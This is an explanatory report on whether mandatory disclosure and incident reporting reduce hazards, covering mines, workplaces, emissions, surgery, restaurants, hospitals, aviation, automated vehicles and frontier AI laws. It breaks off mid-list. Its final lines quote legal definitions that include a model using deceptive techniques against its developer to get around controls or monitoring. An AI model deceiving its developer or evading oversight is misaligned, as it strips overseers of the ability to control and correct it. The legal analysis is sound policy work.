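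*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file with mines whose owners did not. Citations (inspectors' formal notices of violations) and injuries both fell at the filing companies' mines relative to the others. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports the working-paper estimates for 151 mine owners, an 11 percent fall in citations per inspection hour and a 13 percent fall in injuries.

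Mine operators report their own injuries, so a fall in injuries could just mean that they reported fewer of them. But citations, which inspectors issue, fell by almost as much, and inspectors had no obvious reason to go easier on listed companies. Labour productivity also fell at these mines. Spending more time on safety could cause that, but underreporting injuries would not.

The pressure seems to have come from investors. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, examined share prices when companies disclosed an imminent-danger order. Inspectors issue these orders when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before the operator fixes it. Companies lost 0.39 percent of their value on average, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. Some of that loss may reflect the danger itself, which would have worried investors wherever they read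 about it.

The main weakness is the comparison between listed and unlisted owners, which differ in more than their filings. Three months before the law passed, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A listed company owned the mine, and other listed companies may have tightened their safety rules for fear of a similar disaster.

A study of workplace inspections has a cleaner comparison. In May 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1 percent of inspections led to penalties that large. The agency's head called the policy "regulation by shaming".

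Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson mainly studied other workplaces nearby, and found that a press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at those in the same sector within 5 kilometres.

Johnson's 2017 draft estimates the effect of a press release in two steps. Later inspections of an employer's neighbours found 0.45 fewer violations when the employer's penalty was just above the cutoff than when it was just below. But OSHA applied its rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. If those extra press releases caused the whole difference, each prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45 ÷ 0.26). Inspections found an average of 2.36 violations when there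 was no press release.

Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any error. Another version of the comparison in the draft found 0.63 fewer violations. Dividing that by 0.26 gives about 2.4 violations prevented per inspection, slightly more than the average of 2.36. The result for accidents is even less plausible. Areas averaged about 0.28 inspections over three years that were triggered by a death or by three or more workers going to hospital, and crossing the cutoff led to 0.13 fewer. Dividing 0.13 by 0.26 gives half an accident prevented per press release, which is more than the average area had. Luck has probably exaggerated the effect on accidents.

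The evidence that press releases had some effect is much better. OSHA did not announce the cutoffs, so employers could hardly aim to stay below them, and Johnson found no unusual cluster of penalties on either side of them. Tests at false cutoffs showed no effect. Two of OSHA's regions had used the $40,000 rule since at least 2002. Before 2009, violations near penalised workplaces fell in those regions but not in the others. Nearby firms in other sectors did not improve, which fits OSHA's practice of distributing its releases through local newspapers and trade publications.

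Violations of rules not named in the press release also fell, by at least as much as violations of the safety rules that were named. This suggests that employers were not only preparing for the next inspection, since they would then have concentrated on the named rules.

The draft equated one press release with at least 40 inspections, and the published article raised this to 210. The draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, but in a 2022 presentation Johnson reported effects up to 50 kilometres away. Either number is large for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1 percent of workplaces a year. But the policy depended on people who could pressure employers. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Effects were also larger in areas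 with strong local newspapers.

Under OSHA's policy, the regulator wrote the reports and the employer had nothing to file, so it is not strictly mandatory disclosure. Because the policy covered only the worst offenders, each report was also more likely to make the news than one filing among thousands.

### Emissions at plants that do not report

Since 2010 the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required American facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions, without requiring them to emit less. About 8,000 facilities report, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the data on a searchable website. Power plants are useful for testing the programme's effect because the government already collected data on their emissions, including those of small plants. These earlier data were public but came out only every year or two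 and took a lot of work to use, so the programme, as with the mines, mainly made existing information more prominent.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) uses difference-in-differences to compare about 2,000 reporting and non-reporting power plants between 2004 and 2018. Reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide per unit of electricity by 7 percent relative to the others, and alternative versions of the analysis gave cuts of 4 to 10 percent. The cut was 14 percent at plants owned by S&P 500 companies, which suggests that shareholders may have contributed.

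This comparison has a serious weakness, because it includes plants of every size instead of only those close to 25,000 tons, and a huge coal plant may have little in common with a small oil-fired generator. Natural gas became cheap during the same period, and coal and oil plants that had to report were more likely than others to change fuel. Large coal plants may have switched because they had more to gain from cheap gas. Yang and colleagues ask why a coal plant just above the threshold would switch more readily than a similar one just below it, but that would be a good argument only if they had limited the comparison to those plants.

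Their most striking result was that, among companies with plants on both sides of the threshold, emission rates rose by 25 to 56 percent at the plants that did not have to report. Across all of a company's plants, there was no measurable fall. In the later version of the study, published in the Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance, Yang and colleagues conclude that companies strategically moved emissions to where they did not have to disclose them.

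Displacement of this kind is a form of gaming. The reported figure is accurate and the reporting plant is cleaner, but some of the pollution has moved elsewhere. Displacement can also mislead researchers, because dirtier non-reporting plants make the reporting plants look better by comparison. When Yang and colleagues excluded the non-reporting plants owned by reporting companies, the estimated cut shrank from 7.1 to 6.4 percent, so displacement does not explain most of the reduction.

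Displacement is also unlikely to have cancelled the whole gain. If a large plant emits a million tons a year and cuts its rate by 7 percent, it emits 70,000 fewer tons at the same output. A small plant must start reporting once it reaches 25,000 tons, so the company would need at least three small plants to emit those 70,000 tons without reporting them. The average company in the study owned four plants that reported and only one or two that didn't.

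The failure to find a fall at company level may instead be due to limited data. Companies with at least one reporting plant account for 93 percent of the company-level observations, which leaves only about 50 for comparison. The margin of error just allows for a true fall of 6 or 7 percent. The estimated rise at non-reporting plants depends on the same small comparison group, and the lower estimate of 25 percent is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The study gives good reason to suspect displacement, but its estimates of the amount are unreliable.

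Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, concludes that reporting rules should cover as much as possible. A lower reporting threshold would cover more plants but create more paperwork for small ones. Lawmakers could also make each company report a total for all its plants, so that it gained nothing by moving emissions between them, though it could still buy power from another company's plant. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a theoretical paper, predicts a similar problem between jurisdictions with different rules.

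Emission rates can also fall without displacement or any benefit to the climate. If a firm emits 100 tons a year and raises its output from 100 units to 108, its emissions per unit fall by 7 percent but its total emissions stay the same. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found this pattern among firms in the American programme, whose emissions fell relative to their size while their total emissions did not fall any faster than those of unaffected firms. *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (2026) studied disclosure rules in 45 countries and estimated a cut of 7.5 percent, but again in emissions relative to firm size.

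*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* is more encouraging. It found that industrial facilities in the American programme cut their actual emissions by 7.9 percent after the data were published. Facilities seem to have compared themselves with their peers and worried about future legislation. Measuring emissions without publishing them apparently had no effect, which suggests that firms don't improve simply by learning their own figures.

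The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program may not last. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 categories of emitter. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to 30 October while it worked on the proposal (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). Ending the reporting requirement would create another natural experiment if the government kept collecting emissions data from power plants by other means.

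### Choosing healthier patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. These figures should be more reliable than most because a hospital can hardly conceal a death. But surgeons have some choice over whom they operate on, and that choice can affect their death rates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon sees 80 low-risk patients and 20 high-risk patients. With surgery, 1 percent of the low-risk patients and 10 percent of the high-risk patients would die. Without surgery, 20 percent of the high-risk patients would die. The surgeon turns away 15 of the high-risk patients.

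| | Operating on everyone | Turning away 15 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100 | 85 |
| Expected deaths after surgery | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Published death rate | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Expected deaths among patients turned away | 0 | 3 |
| Expected deaths in total | 2.8 | 4.3 |

The published death rate almost halves, while total deaths rise by half, and every figure is true.

Both states tried to prevent this by adjusting death rates for how ill the patients were. If the adjustment were perfect, a surgeon would gain nothing by refusing difficult cases, because expected deaths would fall along with actual deaths. But a surgeon who examines two patients with identical records may see that one is much frailer, and refusing that patient still improves the surgeon's adjusted death rate.

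Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used national data from Medicare, the government insurance scheme for older Americans, to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states. They followed patients at risk of cardiac surgery, not only those who had it, because selection would have looked like better medicine in a study of surgical patients alone.

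Dranove and colleagues found that providers did select their patients. The report cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals. Overall, however, patients received more treatment and had worse results, especially the sicker ones. The economists concluded that the report cards had made patients and society worse off, "at least in the short run".

That qualification matters because a hospital can turn away a patient the day after a report card appears but may need years to improve its surgery. The study also covers only older patients. It includes only two states with report cards, so a change in either state's health system around the time its report cards appeared could distort the result.

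Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviews later work and finds that when report cards are public, providers improve quality but also select patients. Surgeons want a better public record, and avoiding difficult patients is one way to get it. Keeping the report cards confidential might remove that temptation, but it could also remove the incentive to improve care.

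### A famous success in doubt

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades owe much of their reputation to a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie. They reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent, compared with the rest of California, after the county introduced grades in January 1998. They also found that hygiene scores rose and that diners paid attention to the grades. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the illness result came up in 61 percent of the policy debates they could identify.

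Ho and colleagues had wanted to build on the result with a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. While designing it, they found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20 percent fall would be hard to detect. To see why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data, which had covered 1995–1999, to 1983–2009.

The longer record showed that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were falling well before any restaurant posted a grade. The original study began in 1995, after the peak, and compared Los Angeles with all of California, including northern areas little affected by the outbreak. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern California counties, they found almost the same "effect", although none of those counties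 had changed its grading policy.

Ho and colleagues also found a problem in Jin and Leslie's model. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, to allow for anything that affected hospital admissions generally. Their model assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but the two trends differed. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption, the estimated effect of grading disappeared.

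Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply. They still found a pronounced decline in illness in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that it was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. Grading might have improved kitchens in neighbouring counties, much as OSHA's press releases improved nearby workplaces. For example, a restaurant chain could have raised its standards on both sides of the county line. But illness began to fall years before the grades were introduced, which the outbreak would explain and this spillover would not.

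The reanalysis does not prove that grades are useless. In an earlier version, Ho and colleagues noted that better methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions. They also did not re-examine the other two findings, on hygiene scores and diners. There is still good evidence that the reported hygiene scores improved, but little evidence either way on whether fewer people fell ill.

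An improvement in a restaurant's inspection score is less reassuring when the inspector knows the score will be posted in the window. An owner who is one point short of an A has a strong reason to argue, and the inspector has little to gain by refusing. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors in Los Angeles became more lenient over time. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Using inspectors therefore prevents restaurants from inventing their scores but does not guarantee that the scores are informative.

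Diners do seem to respond when hygiene scores are easy to see. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which the review website Yelp displayed San Francisco's existing scores. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell 12 percent relative to those for higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9 percent and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. Like the first Los Angeles results, these findings cover customers and scores, so they cannot show whether anyone avoided food poisoning.

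### What firms can leave out of the figure

The studies suggest that disclosure is most likely to reduce a hazard when the firm has no easier way to improve its record.

| Hazard | Who produced the figure | Easiest way to improve only the figure | Evidence on the hazard itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Inspectors for citations, companies for injuries | Leave injuries out | Probably fell |
| Workplaces near a named violator | Inspectors | None obvious | Probably fell, by an uncertain amount |
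| Power-plant emissions | Companies | Pollute more at small plants | Fell at reporting plants, unclear overall |
| Bypass surgery | Hospitals and state agencies | Refuse frail patients | Rose for sicker patients in the short run |
| Restaurant hygiene | Inspectors | Persuade the inspector to be generous | Unclear |

Inspectors produced the most convincing data in the two cases where danger probably fell. Inspection makes false reporting harder, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since inspectors also graded the restaurants. Whether the firm can choose what goes into its figure seems to matter more. A surgeon can quickly improve a safety record by refusing a risky patient, but a mining company would have to do something slower and more expensive, such as selling its most dangerous mine to an unlisted owner, whose violations would never appear in a filing to investors.

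Five policies are too few to test this properly, and they differ in other ways that could matter. Mine owners had to worry about investors, and many of the employers near a workplace shamed in a press release had unions, but a frail patient turned away by a surgeon has little power over anyone. Some of the estimates also deserve more trust than others. Nobody published a re-examination of the restaurant finding for sixteen years, and by then cities had spent millions of dollars on grading. The mine and press-release results each depend mainly on one research project, and nobody has yet re-examined them in a comparable way.

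Lawmakers can make this kind of gaming harder by widening what the figure covers. A hospital could report deaths among everyone it admitted with a heart attack, rather than only among the people it operated on. Refusing to operate on a frail patient would no longer help its record, because the patient would still count. The wider figure would measure any one surgeon's skill less precisely, and at small hospitals it would fluctuate from year to year by chance.

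## How many incidents mandatory reporting misses

A missing incident report is harder to spot than a missing pay-gap report, because every employer covered by a pay-gap law must file one. A hospital that reports no injured patients may have injured none, failed to notice the injuries, or noticed them and kept quiet, and its filing looks the same in all three cases.

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, how many are noticed, and how many of those the firm reports. Suppose a hospital harms 100 patients a year. Staff notice 40 cases and the hospital reports 20. After a safety campaign, it harms 80 patients, but staff notice 60 cases and the hospital reports 45. Reports have more than doubled even though the hospital is safer, so a regulator that ranked hospitals by their number of reports would penalize this one for improving.

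### Checking hospital reports against medical records

To measure how many incidents go unreported, researchers need a list of incidents that does not depend on the reports, so they can check whether each one has a matching report. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice for hospitals. Reviewers read the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients and identified those harmed by their care. HHS OIG then asked each hospital whether staff had recorded the harm in its internal incident system.

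Hospitals had captured only 40 of 293 harmful events from October 2008, or 14 percent, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Severity made little difference, as staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Most of the missing reports seem to have come from confusion about what counted as harm. Hospital managers thought staff had not recognised 62 percent of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Managers at 34 hospitals said they expected staff to report any harm, but none of these hospitals had a list of events that staff must report.

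Another 25 percent were events that staff normally did report. Managers suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them. These explanations may be unreliable, because managers were guessing at other people's reasons two years later and may have preferred to blame confusion rather than concealment. Even if staff had reported all of this 25 percent, the systems would have captured only 38 percent of the total.

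Incomplete reporting can also direct safety work to the wrong problems. Some managers worried that the reports drew resources towards sudden, visible events such as falls and away from harm that develops slowly, such as blood clots.

The systems had improved by October 2018, though it is unclear by how much. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals missed 49 percent of these events, down from 86 percent a decade earlier. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) notes that it was unclear whether hospitals had captured another 16 percent. Hospitals had definitely captured only 94 of the 266 events, or 35 percent.

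Narrow definitions were still the main problem. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm. Another 20 percent were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying illness. Only 8 percent were events that staff thought they should have captured. Some hospitals required a report only when a patient died or suffered serious injury, so a hospital with a broader definition would record more incidents even if its care was equally safe.

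Hospitals can capture an event internally without reporting it to a regulator. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 captured events and found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body. Hospitals had reported five of those 15, and had not told state authorities about two events that contributed to patients' deaths.

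Fifteen events are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share reported could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 60 percent. HHS OIG also counted an event as unreported when the hospital did not know whether it had filed a report, which may understate the share reported. But reporting was also low for the 2008 events. State rules required hospitals to report 35 of them, and hospitals reported only three events of any kind. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* attributes most of that shortfall to hospitals not identifying the events, which heavier penalties for withholding reports would not solve.

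### Injuries missing from every list

Medical records gave HHS OIG a fairly complete list of incidents to check reports against. For workplace injuries, every available list has gaps, so researchers use a method called capture-recapture. It uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases appear on neither.

Suppose employers report 600 injuries in a government survey, workers file 500 claims for compensation, and 300 injuries appear on both lists. The survey has caught 300 of the 500 injuries in the claims, or 60 percent. If it catches the same share of all injuries, the total is

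600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 800 different injuries, so another 200 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make an injury more likely to appear on the other. In practice, a broken leg is more likely than a sore back to appear on both lists, so there are too many matches and the estimated total is too low. Clerical errors have the opposite effect, because a misspelt name can make one injury look like two.

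Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues applied this approach in Michigan in a 2006 paper, *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* They matched the federal government's survey of employers with workers' compensation claims and other records from 1999 to 2001. The national system had missed 61 percent of the injuries and illnesses they found, and up to 68 percent once they estimated the cases missing from every list. Some of this shortfall may arise because the survey leaves out certain workers, such as the self-employed. The result still suggests that a fall in the official injury count is weak evidence that work has become safer, unless another source shows the same fall.

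### When fines produce too many reports

Raising the fine for failing to file a report, in response to missing reports, can backfire, as the economist Előd Takáts shows in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). Takáts studied banks, which must report suspected money laundering to the government. A bank can be fined if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but it loses little by reporting an innocent customer. As the fine rises, the bank reports customers it only faintly suspects. If it eventually reports everyone, the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nobody.

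With invented numbers, suppose that 10 of a bank's 1,000 transactions are criminal and that investigators have time to examine 20.

| | Moderate fine | Very high fine |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions reported | 20 | 500 |
| Criminal transactions among them | 8 | 10 |
| Share of reports that are useful | 40% | 2% |
| Criminals found by examining 20 reports at random | 8 | 0.4 on average |

The higher fine produces a more complete set of reports but lets nearly all the criminals escape. The harm would be smaller if a computer could sort the reports cheaply, or if banks credibly ranked their suspicions so that investigators could start with the strongest.

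Takáts's evidence comes from the United States, where fines and reports both rose in the early 2000s while prosecutions for money laundering fell. That fits the model, but it is not a natural experiment, because investigators' priorities changed after the attacks of September 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions even if the reports had remained just as useful. Takáts suggests lower fines and a small fee for each report, so that banks would think before filing. A fee would be risky where reports are already scarce, as in hospitals. A clearer definition of what to report would be a safer way to reduce unhelpful reports.

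### Protecting the person who reports

Another way to get more reports is to make reporting safer for the person who made the mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the TWA crew.

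The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. But pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over as an independent operator. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

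Pilots who file reports also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents do not qualify.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and supplements separate rules that require airlines to report accidents. One detailed report can reveal a hazard that nobody knew about, such as a confusing chart. But the number of reports cannot show how common a hazard is or whether flying has become safer, and NASA warns users against treating the reports as a representative sample. Filing can give pilots immunity from penalties, so they have the strongest reason to file when someone else may have noticed the mistake.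 Errors visible on an air traffic controller's radar are therefore probably over-represented. Reports could also rise because more pilots had heard about the immunity.

### Telling the people affected

Data breach laws require organisations to notify the people who may be harmed. California's law, which took effect in 2003, applies to organisations that lose certain personal data, and most other states soon passed similar laws. People who receive a notice can watch for fraud or close an account. Firms may also protect their data better to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

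States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare changes in identity theft in states with and without them. Their 2011 paper, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

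Complaints are a kind of incident report, and most victims never file one. If the notices made people more likely to discover a fraud and complain, the true reduction was larger than 6.1 percent. But the result is not very certain, because an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Notification also misses any break-in that a firm never detects.

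### Crashes of automated vehicles

One mandatory incident reporting system already covers AI. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive.

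| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, where the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

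The duty to report applies if the system was switched on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so handing control back to the driver a second before impact doesn't exempt a company. The five days begin when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not confirmed the facts. These rules leave a company less room than a hospital has to decide that an event does not count.

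The 2025 amendment relaxed the order by giving companies more than one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up. The amendment also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed away.

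The amendment also ended the requirement that companies file a report every month even if they had nothing to declare. This change is less noticeable but may matter more for finding missing incidents. Monthly reports make it somewhat harder to hide a crash, because a company must either file a false statement or visibly miss a filing. Dropping them, along with some other requirements, saved the industry 5,639 hours a year, or about 50 hours per company. That is a modest saving for losing one of the few ways to tell whether a company that reported no crashes had none or failed to report them.

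The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026) that it would keep the requirements as they are and planned to write them into permanent regulations. It rejected calls for independent verification, saying that checking would delay reports and add to companies' costs. Instead, it compares the filings with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. This informal version of matching should work best for deaths and other crashes that attract attention.

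### Late, incomplete and redacted crash reports

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report filed 180 days late could in theory cost $5 million.

Actual penalties have been much smaller than the maximum. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, about 1 percent of the current maximum, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Cruise had filed on time, so a regulator that checked only whether reports arrived would have missed the omission.

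NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla in August 2025 after finding that the company had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes happened, according to *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025). In October the agency sent Tesla a formal letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (NHTSA, 2025). The agency could spot these delays because each report gives the date of the crash, but the same check would not have revealed a crash that Tesla had never reported.

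Even a complete report may tell the public little. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas with driver assistance switched on were stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons Tesla redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found more deaths in the filings and raised the same concern about redaction. NHTSA receives the full text and can investigate, but journalists and rival engineers cannot learn from the redacted explanations.

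### Crash counts without miles

Ranking companies by the number of crashes they report is misleading because they do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A company with more crashes may simply do more driving. Even with mileage data, crash counts under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* would be hard to compare, because some carmakers receive data from their vehicles almost immediately after a crash, while others may not hear about it unless the owner contacts them. This difference is greatest for Level 2 systems, which are mostly in privately owned cars.

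The two problems can reverse a comparison, as these invented numbers show:

| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 20 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting criteria | 100 | 40 |
| Share the carmaker learns about | 90% | 25% |
| Crashes reported | 90 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 2.0 |

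Carmaker A reports nine times as many crashes as carmaker B. Per mile driven, A still looks almost twice as dangerous, even though its system is actually twice as safe.

In 2026, NHTSA declined to require mileage in the reports. It regards the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding defects, since a single strange crash can expose one whatever the mileage. But buyers and legislators need mileage to judge which system is safer.

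Better crash detection would also require measures beyond the order, which obliges companies to report what they learn but not to seek further details. A carmaker that collects little data from its vehicles will have fewer crashes to report. This is a version of the incentive not to test for hazards, and the remedy is similar. A regulator could require every vehicle with such a system to record when the system was switched on and to alert the manufacturer after a serious crash.

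## What the frontier AI reporting laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report on safety. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties but also requires developers to reduce risks.

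### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting operations from any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

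Under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. It also cannot be fined under the law for ignoring its duties, because the penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that regulators can also designate smaller models.

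| Law | Signed or adopted | Main duties begin | Usual deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, but January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | 2024 (Act), 2025 (code) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

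New York's law became much weaker before it took effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version legislators passed in June 2025 for requiring developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor then negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the entire original text, is close to California's law, and does not restrict which models a developer may release.

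### What developers must publish

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risk, how it uses outside testers and how it protects a model's weights (the numbers set during training, which a thief would need to run a copy). The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a weaker policy could be in force for a month before the public learns of it.

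Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than an ordinary product page: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put this in the system card, a document that many developers already publish with a new model.

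A developer needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however capable, because the duty begins when the developer makes the model available to someone else. Giving outsiders access mainly to test the model does not trigger this duty.

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require developers to send the state an unredacted framework or transparency report, whereas carmakers must give the federal regulator unredacted crash reports.

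### What only the government sees

Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the state must agree to the change. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

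An earlier draft would have required developers to publish these assessments, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for its hearing on 11 September 2025.

 

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not the internal-use summaries. The law also does not let the office order a developer to change anything.

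The wording may also leave a gap, because a developer must summarise "any assessment" and one that made no assessment would have nothing to send. The developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, and the developer must follow that framework. This closes part of the gap, but the developer still decides how often and how thoroughly to assess those risks.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

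The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring

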